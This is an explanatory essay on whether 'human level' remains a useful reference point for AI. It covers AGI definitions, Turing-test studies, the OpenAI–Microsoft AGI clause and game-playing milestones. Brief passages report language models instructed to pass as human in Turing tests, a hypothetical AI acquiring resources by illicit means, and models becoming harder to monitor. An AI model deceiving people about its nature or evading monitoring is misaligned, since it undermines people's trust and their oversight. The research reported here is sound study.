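# Human-level performance as a reference point for AI, and what could replace it

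## What "human level" means and why it may stop being useful

Human-level performance in artificial intelligence (AI) is performance equal to that of a stated person or group on stated tasks. Researchers have compared machines with people since the field began in the 1950s, and they still describe many milestones this way, such as a program playing checkers better than its author or answering science questions as well as a graduate student. A system is superhuman at a task if it beats the best person at it by a stated measure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks. Artificial superintelligence is a system that far outperforms people on nearly all cognitive tasks.

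Comparing AI with people worked well enough while machines were plainly worse at most things. Some writers argue that the comparison stops being informative once machines match people, and propose comparing AI with companies, research fields or human civilisation instead. Whether they are right depends on the purpose of the comparison and on details that people usually leave out when they say "human level".

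### What the phrase leaves out

Definitions used in expert surveys show how much the meaning of "human level" can vary. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) reports surveys in which experts estimated when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. According to AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, the definition in two later surveys, from 2016 and 2022, was that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could meet the earlier definition long before the later one, which covers every task, compares machines with the people who do the work, and requires them to be cheaper.

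Loose definitions of "human level" have odd implications. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who led the online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Bostrom's book, observed there that almost everyone once worked in farming. If human level means being able to replace most people in their jobs, farm machinery may have reached it long ago. AI Impacts also imagines an AI that replaces all hairdressers with slightly worse but very cheap haircuts, and asks whether that counts as human level.

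The time and tools people are given affect a human score as much as the choice of people and tasks. One of the reasoning tests in the UK Biobank health study gives people two minutes for 13 questions, so the score partly measures speed, which is hardly a constraint on a computer. A person with a day and a search engine would set a different standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that "human" comes with no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of resources, and concludes that human-level intelligence is a "sociological comparison", not a definition. That seems right when "human level" is used without those details, but too strong when they are specified. "As accurate as these forty nurses on these two hundred questions, in two hours, without the internet" is a good reference point, though a narrow one.

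Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguished a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost from one that does so for the price of a human. She wrote that the any-cost machine could plausibly come years earlier and should excite economists much less, though people often imagine the two arriving together. A machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to run would put almost nobody out of work, but it would still be relevant to how people respond to human-level AI and to whether such a system might use illicit means to acquire resources. The human-cost machine is the relevant one for jobs, very fast economic growth and the ordinary commercial use of AI to build better AI. AI Impacts noted that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap between the two machines. It also warned that an early system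 might be much slower than a person, and it declined to estimate the gap.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results, and a system can have either without the other.

### Threshold, unit and judge

People use humans as a reference point for AI in three ways: as a threshold for a system to cross, a unit for measuring the system, or a judge who sets the test and marks the answers.

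Most AI testing has used human-level performance as a threshold. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), tests of language understanding and contests in games such as Go often take human performance as the main yardstick, and researchers celebrate the systems that beat it. Once a system is well past that threshold, as calculators are at long division, showing that it still beats people teaches us nothing new.

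A unit based on human performance can remain useful after AI surpasses people. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) compare such a unit to horsepower, which is also used for mills and light bulbs. Their scale gives a test question the difficulty level L = −log₁₀(p), where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly. A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. In practice, the steps were uneven. When the researchers calibrated the scale against human test data, a one-step increase in the level assigned by a rubric divided the share of people who succeeded by about 17 for questions that mainly test attention and by about 5 for knowledge, but barely changed it for comprehension. The scale also has a ceiling. With some eight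 billion people alive, it ends just short of level 10, at questions that only one living person could answer. Horsepower has no such ceiling because engineers defined it as a fixed amount of physical power, which can be measured without a horse.

Each use can fail while the others still work. Calculators passed every human threshold in arithmetic, but a clerk can still check a sum, and the clerk's hours still measure the work saved. If nobody has ever proved a certain theorem, there is no human working time to measure the task by, but mathematicians may still be able to check a proof. Human judgment can also fail first. A marker with no medical training may not be able to tell a sound treatment plan from a plausible bad one, even if the system that wrote the plan is worse than any doctor.

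### Five claims about lost meaning

The argument that "human level" loses its meaning bundles together five claims, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality.

The most famous reason "human level" may stop being useful is that AI may pass through the human range, from the weakest performer to the best, too quickly for the level to matter. In the standard image of this, from page 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes human-level machine intelligence as a stop on a railway line, with superhuman intelligence the next stop, a short distance on. He wrote that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and was likely to "swoosh right by".

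AI will pass through the human range quickly only if that range is narrow compared with the progress AI makes in a year or two, and if progress doesn't stall within it. The *superintelligence review* on Miles Brundage's website reports that Bostrom follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in thinking that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. This is an intuition, since nobody has built a scale to measure these differences. Even if a superintelligence would be far above Einstein, AI could still take a long time to reach Einstein's level. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes, has a better argument. Clever people design machines, so a machine that surpassed them at this could design even better machines, and progress would speed up at about the point where it passed them.

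The experts in Bostrom's surveys thought a fast transition less likely than he did. Their combined estimates gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and 75 percent within thirty, though Bostrom warned that the samples were small and the opinions unreliable. If the transition takes thirty years, "human level" will be a useful comparison for that whole period, but if it takes two, reaching human level will give little warning and may go unnoticed. The neuroscientist Christof Koch remarked in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* that there might be nothing like the sonic boom of 1947 to announce it. We know how long the transition took for single tasks such as chess, but its length for general ability is still a guess.

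Grace objected to the phrase for a different reason, which doesn't depend on any assumption about speed. Skills develop at different rates, so by the time a machine matches people at the last human skill, it will be far better than them at many others. A machine "at least as good as a human at everything" would therefore look extremely superhuman, and it would never have been at human level overall. Researchers often call this uneven profile "jaggedness", and it is not new. Bostrom's survey of game-playing programs includes Dr. Fill, which entered a crossword tournament in 2012. It completed the puzzle that people found hardest without a mistake, but got stuck on a couple that involved writing answers backwards or diagonally.

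NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports a similar dispute from November 2026. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which he had completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Other users objected that the teenagers had 17 years of training first, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. If the proof holds up, Musk and LeCun can both be right about the facts, because they were talking about different tasks.

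Unevenness would matter less if AI's weaker skills all caught up at about the same time, because AI and humans would then be roughly equal for a short period. It also doesn't affect narrow comparisons, such as how well each translates contracts. But it is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's image of AI quickly passing Humanville. Across all tasks, machines began to overtake humans with the first calculating machines and still haven't finished. Bostrom's claim must therefore be about general ability or about one task at a time.

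A third criticism is that the reference population is a choice. Good's machine had to surpass any man "however clever", while the surveys that Bostrom cites asked only for a typical human. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers mostly compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers, usually from rich Western countries. Having to choose is not in itself a defect, and they point out that the metre also rests on consensus. It is a problem only if reasonable choices give different verdicts and people can't agree on one, which seems to be the case in public debate about AGI. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said that for many tasks AGI had already arrived and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point".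 He proposed judging AI by whether it does useful work and generates "profitable tokens", a measure that suits his company's business. TechRadar's writer objected to using profit as a measure because scams are also profitable.

Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world's population as the baseline. They use language models to estimate how everyone would do on a test from the results of the people who have taken it. To check the method, they had models predict a full sample's known success rates from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On international school tests in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' raw scores correlated at about 0.83, so the models appear to have made the match worse on this more varied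 material. A baseline for all humanity has yet to be achieved.

Human performance also changes as people's tools improve. A system can beat a baseline set with one year's tools and still do worse than people using the tools available when it is tested. Researchers can update the baseline, but it will then rise as AI advances, since AI is one of the tools. This matters only if the tools raise people's performance a lot and a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone, because if the person adds nothing, the "human" score is just the AI's own.

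AI companies have begun to rely on this changing reference point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published after the company paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and would let those limits move as human capabilities grow. To measure how smart a model is, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity doesn't use a human baseline, so applying the limits to it would require some way to convert scores into a comparison with people. That would again raise every question about which people to compare with and which tools they can use.

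The claim with the most serious consequences is that people cannot set or mark tests far above their own ability. For marking, this is true only when checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it and there is no independent way to settle the result. The rules of chess determine the winner, so a spectator who understands none of the moves can still see who won. Proofs can settle results in mathematics, and experiments can do so in much of science. A thirty-year economic plan or a long piece of legal strategy has no such check, or none that gives a result in time to be useful. Setting tests is a separate difficulty because, although an examiner can pose a problem that nobody can solve, an answer key can cover only questions that somebody has already answered.

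### Why people keep the comparison

Romero and colleagues still keep the human reference, which they call critical for working out which human tasks AI can automate. The threshold for that question is modest. AI has to match the people who now do the job, at their wages and with their usual tools. For an employer with one kind of work to be done, it matters little how fast AI improves or how uneven its abilities are across other tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that human level is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold. It would instead use a finer comparison with people, asking which parts of human competence AI systems replicate, scale up or bypass.

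Romero and colleagues also value the comparison for informing policy-makers and the public about risks, because everyone has an intuition about what people can and cannot do. This reason is weaker than it looks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how skill carries over from one task to another are badly wrong for AI systems, because these systems lack some of the processes behind human performance, such as the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Someone who hears that a system passed a medical exam will assume it can do everything else a doctor can. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further, claiming that many prominent tests mislead the public into thinking that AI is becoming "human-like", and that the results are probably oversold for economic and political reasons. It is plausible that the tests mislead people, who confuse human-level with human-like, but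 the explanation for the overselling is an inference about motives. Still, a baseline that specifies which people and which tasks it covers would mislead fewer readers than "human level" alone, and it is hard to think of another unit that a minister or a newspaper reader could use.

The need for oversight seems likely to outlast the other reasons for comparing AI with people. As long as people are responsible for what AI systems do, somebody has to know whether people can check the work, and a measure that leaves people out can't show that. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It proposes measuring progress by perplexity, but basing the criteria for going beyond the first capability threshold mainly on whether the models can still be monitored.

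## From the Turing test to definitions of artificial general intelligence

The best-known test of machine intelligence uses people as both the threshold and the judge. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the current standard version, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

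Typing keeps looks and voices out of the contest, and the questions can be about almost anything. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But his game does penalise a machine for being too good at sums. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for 34,957 plus 70,764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A computer could answer correctly at once, but a witness who did that for every sum would soon look like a machine.

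Turing was aware of the asymmetry. He remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic", and he asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it needn't trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well anyway. This answer is fair while machines are still catching up with people, since passing would be an achievement and failing would prove little. It helps less once a machine has overtaken them, because the machine would have to hide any further gain in speed or accuracy to pass, so the test can't measure it. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review that compares artificial networks with the brain, makes a similar point about ChatGPT, which may not seem human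 because it replies too quickly and with too few spelling and grammar mistakes.

### A Turing test with modern systems

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays participants in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human.

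Three of the AI systems were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. They told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

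Jones and Bergen later ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants, in which every game lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
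| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

By their criterion, a system passes if interrogators can't pick out the person significantly more often than chance. All three models with the persona passed. LLaMa's weakest result was among the undergraduates, who chose it as the person in 45 percent of 108 games. With that sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 55 percent, so those students may have had some ability to detect it. GPT-4.5's result is much firmer, because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person.

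The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's overall win rate, from 36 to 73 percent, and raised LLaMa's from 38 to 56. The models knew the same facts and could do the same mathematics with or without it. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, since every AI system depends on some instruction and developers could train a model to behave this way without one. That seems to justify the claim that these systems passed. But if a paragraph about slang can move a system from a clear fail to a clear pass, the result is weak evidence of how intelligent the system is. Jones and Bergen suggest treating the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

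The details of the games support this reading. The researchers delayed the AI systems' messages according to their length, which hid the machines' speed. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Judging a witness to be human because it didn't know something was among the best predictors of a correct verdict. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that "the real issue isn't raw brainpower", since AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and that the models won by making the kind of mistakes people make.

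A system that interrogators pick as the human over a real person 73 percent of the time is not strictly indistinguishable from a person, because interrogators who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would not tie either, since some people come closer than others to what an interrogator expects of a human. This means a score above 50 percent measures how well a system fits those expectations. Expectations also explain some of ELIZA's wins, which came from interrogators who thought no AI would be so rude.

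The pass mark is also open to dispute. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, so a machine would fulfil the prediction by winning at least 30 percent of its games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so even without the persona, about a quarter of a century late, and ELIZA came close among the Prolific participants. Turing offered the figure as a forecast and never called it a pass mark, but the choice of threshold changes the result. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass at 30 percent and fail at 50 percent.

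The Turing test is still useful for measuring deception, because deception depends on human judgment. A fraudster's bot that poses as somebody's colleague has to convince people, however clever it is. Jones and Bergen found no consistent sign that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were better at telling bots from humans. They didn't specifically recruit experts or pay people for correct answers, so people with training and a reason to care might do better.

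### Where the term AGI comes from

Turing's game tests general ability without listing the abilities that matter. Later researchers tried to list them when defining artificial general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, coined the term independently for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

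The definition in Goertzel's book doesn't mention people. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. So the field had an alternative to human comparison from early on. But "reasonable" and "a variety" are too vague for anyone to judge when a system qualifies. One could argue that a chess program with a good memory meets the definition, or that no machine ever will. The recent frameworks all return to comparison with people, probably because it offers a way to put numbers on general intelligence.

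### Three ways to set the threshold

The frameworks require AGI to be both good at tasks and good at many of them, but they combine these requirements differently. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a series of stages. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the framework's main distinction as between depth, meaning performance on specific tasks, and breadth, meaning generality across tasks. The levels of depth are percentiles of human performance. A system can therefore be deep and narrow, like a chess engine, or broad and shallow, like a chatbot that is mediocre at everything. The framework avoids the need to name a single date for AGI's arrival, but anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to pick a level and decide how many tasks count as general.

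*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a single threshold for AGI, which is to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of mental abilities and the skill at each. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Most major clinical intelligence tests follow the theory explicitly or implicitly. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each 10 points, and call a system that earns all 100 an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

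| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, such as remembering a correction from last week. They read, write and calculate quickly, but their marks for speed were low because GPT-4 couldn't attempt the tasks with images and sound, and GPT-5 did them slowly. Answering quickly earns a machine points here, although it would reveal the machine in Turing's game.

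Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the totals depend on debatable choices. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weightings would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. Their "well-educated adult" is closer to an ideal than to a human baseline. Scoring 100 points requires mastering every area tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. They scored models on whether they could do specified tasks, but don't report how a sample of well-educated adults would score. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or on recalling a sequence exactly.

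Burnell and colleagues want to measure people as well. Their framework lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, an evaluator would give the same range of unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Both would work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty.

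This specifies most of what "human level" usually leaves out, but it is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and write that good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing. They suggest a few landmarks but don't call any of them the official threshold for AGI. A system below the median person in even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it.

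The middle landmark is more demanding than it sounds, because half of all people are above the median in any one faculty but far fewer are above it in all ten. If the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share must be larger, since people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it is surely well below half. A machine that was just above the median in every faculty would have a more even profile than most of the people it was compared with. This point is a milder version of Grace's objection that a machine at least as good as people at everything would already be extremely superhuman.

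### One invented system, three verdicts

Suppose a company builds an assistant that earns full marks on nine of the ten abilities in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its model cannot store new memories, so the assistant writes notes to a file after each conversation and searches them before the next one. With these notes, it does slightly better than the median adult on tests of learning and memory. It outperforms 99 percent of people in the other eight faculties of DeepMind's 2026 framework.

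Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give the assistant 90 points and deny that it is an AGI. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a strength in one area to cover for a missing ability in another. Their examples include long inputs and external search, and a note file seems similar. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system accomplishes, not how, and would test the assistant together with its built-in tools. On their approach, it is above the median in all ten faculties. Under Levels of AGI, the assistant has reached a very high level if a system needs to meet that level on most tasks, but it is only just above the median if a system must do so on all of them.

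Small changes can reverse these verdicts. Burnell and colleagues insist that the people in the baseline have access to the same tools as the AI, so the human sample should be allowed to take notes too. If notes helped the people more than they helped the assistant, the assistant could drop from the 55th percentile for memory to the 45th. It would then count as having a significant cognitive weakness, though neither the assistant nor its score of 90 points would have changed.

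If the assistant went from doing mathematics better than anyone in the sample to proving theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove, its score for mathematics would still be 10 out of 10, and its percentiles could barely rise. Because these frameworks were designed to show where AI falls short of people, they do that well but can't measure how far AI surpasses people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, and that later versions of their list will have to include them.

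### When a contract depended on AGI

Researchers can avoid a verdict on whether a system is AGI by publishing the whole profile, as both Hendrycks and Burnell recommend. The parties to a contract need a verdict if somebody's rights depend on whether AGI exists. OpenAI had such a contract with Microsoft, its largest partner. Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, according to *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

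Such a clause gives one company a reason to announce AGI early and the other a reason to deny it for as long as possible, so they needed a judge both could accept. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business in October 2025, the two companies renegotiated. Microsoft secured its intellectual property rights until 2032, and the declaration of AGI was left to an independent panel of experts. The panel settled who would decide, but its members would still have needed a definition. Two experts judging the invented assistant above, one following Hendrycks and the other Burnell, could have reached opposite conclusions in good faith, with a great deal of money at stake.

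The companies had reportedly considered a different test, under which AGI would be an AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. Their objection is hard to answer, but the profit test has an advantage in a contract, since accountants can apply it.

In April 2026 the companies removed the AGI clause. Exame reports that this also ended the panel and any formal duty on OpenAI to announce that it had reached AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances, and that OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap. In July, Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) described the partnership as revised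 "again", with Microsoft giving up exclusive access, though the April terms had already made its licence non-exclusive.

The difficulty of defining AGI does not fully explain why the clause failed. The Decoder cites a report that the immediate cause of the renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared might break their existing agreement. Exame does see a benefit for Microsoft in no longer depending on an abstract definition that is hard to prove. The two companies, which had billions of dollars at stake, replaced the AGI threshold with dates.

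### Whether human intelligence is general

All these definitions treat people as the model of general intelligence, but some critics deny that people are general at all. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks set by our environment and culture. People fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine, and they follow everyday conversation easily only because of what they have already learned about the world. On this view, comparing a system with even a perfectly measured human baseline would show how well it does human tasks, but not how general it is.

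Hendrycks and colleagues use people as the reference point because, they say, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This assumes what critics dispute, that people are an example at all. Burnell and colleagues give more practical reasons. A system with a serious weakness in one of the faculties they list would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, while one with all of people's cognitive abilities could serve as a universal assistant, a personal tutor or a scientific tool. They also think that building such a system would be "a philosophical milestone". The practical reasons hold despite the critics' objection, because offices, schools and laboratories are organised around what people can do. A list of human abilities is therefore a sensible guide to what a system needs in order to work there, even if a differently built mind would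 find the list arbitrary.

The critique is therefore stronger against the word "general" than against the measurements. *The Relativity of AGI* itself says that a claim about AGI makes sense only relative to a stated set of tasks, a way of weighting and scoring them, and a limit on resources. DeepMind's framework meets much of that demand by proposing to fix the faculties, the population and the conditions, though it leaves open how to combine the tasks into a score. It can't support the claim that a system with a perfect profile could do anything at all, but Burnell and colleagues don't make that claim.

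*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. How much this matters depends on how close the system is to the threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one percent of the weight moves from some tasks to others, the average score can change by at most 0.01, so a system well above the threshold will stay above it. Changing the tasks themselves can affect the score more, because a system may solve a problem and then fail when somebody rewords it. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing test questions, and Burnell and colleagues want to keep the tasks secret. The argument was a more serious problem for the Microsoft contract, under which a system just above the threshold would have had very different consequences from one just below it.

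### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang's claim that AGI has already arrived for many tasks is easy to defend if "many tasks" is the standard. It is a claim about depth in many areas, which a scheme of levels could accommodate. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept all his examples and still deny the conclusion, because their definition requires all ten abilities. In October 2025, they wrote that a substantial gap remained. The group included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues also described AGI as a future milestone, though they didn't publish a profile of any real system.

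The score of 57 is a year old and doesn't establish what the latest systems can do, but it shows what a company claiming AGI would have to demonstrate. By this definition, the company must show that its system can store and use new memories over days and weeks, for which GPT-5 scored zero, and must make up the other 33 points that GPT-5 lacked. A new record in mathematics would not raise the score, since GPT-5 already had full marks in that subject. Elon Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived rested on a mathematical proof, so it wouldn't establish even AGI by this definition.

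The standard doesn't fully support Yann LeCun's reply about self-driving cars either. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities such as motor skills, so a system could earn all 100 points without being able to steer a car. The tests of vision and reaction time would cover only some of what driving requires. Burnell and colleagues do include control of a body or a robot, in the faculty they call generation, and they include learning through practice in the faculty of learning. In their framework, a system that needed far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive could do worse in both faculties.

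## Chess and Go after machines passed the best players

For years, the makers of game-playing programs have had to measure how far a machine is above people, which definitions of AGI can't do. Chess programs have been better than the best human player since about 2006, and Go programs since about 2017. Games also provide a long record of how machines reached that level, because players have ratings or ranks and the rules determine who wins.

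### How long machines took to pass through the human range

AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best people in several tasks. The table also includes a form of poker, from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The poker range starts at a better-than-average player.

| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
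| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Limit hold'em poker | 1997 | 2015 | 18 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

A beginner at chess has an Elo rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the human range to 1957, when the first complete chess program apparently played at about 800. That figure comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. The end date of 2006 is firmer, because the program Rybka reached 2902 that year on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, while the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, by 3½ to 2½ according to the Internet Chess Club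 (2025), but six games are too few to show that it was the better player.

The early evidence for Go is just as thin. Programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ranks. The claim that they were better than beginners by 1987 rests on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used an indirect argument for the end of the range. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017. A new version in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasoned that if the May version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. This assumes that an advantage over one opponent carries over to another, as it usually does.

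The three years for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, depend heavily on which people AI Impacts chose. Contestants get five guesses at the category of each photograph. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the bottom of the range on five untrained people, AI Impacts staff and their friends, who took the test without a time limit and got between 11 and 26 percent wrong, with a median of 19. It based the top on one person, the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. That annotator got 5.1 percent wrong. A program called AlexNet beat the untrained group's median in 2012 with 15.3 percent wrong, and another system beat the annotator in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

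The annotator labelled only 1,500 images, so their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 6 percent. The 2015 system may therefore not have been better. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1 percent as average human performance and calls a system superhuman when it makes half as many errors. This definition moves the end of the range to 2017.

### Whether the human range is narrow

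These figures bear on Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small on the scale of possible minds. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains the reasoning. Measured by neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. So even if AI needs ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, it might get from average person to Einstein in a day.

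Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better people. Progress in Go and poker looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. The clearest cases of fast progress were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic. Grace argued that if general ability combines many skills that improve gradually and at different times, it is unlikely to improve much faster than those skills do.

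Yudkowsky compares minds by how they are built, while Grace counts years of research. A small difference in construction could still take engineers decades to reproduce. Years are the better unit for predicting whether "human level" will be a useful description for long, but only if general AI improves as game programs did.

Grace gave some reasons why it might not. Doubling the hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, whereas she estimated that doubling a person's brain size would add about 300. Her estimate used a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so doubling it is an increase of about seven standard deviations, which would predict a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, that gain would raise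 chess skill by one standard deviation, or about 300 points. Grace called the correlations problematic, and the calculation also extrapolates from a weak correlation among normal brains to a brain twice the normal size.

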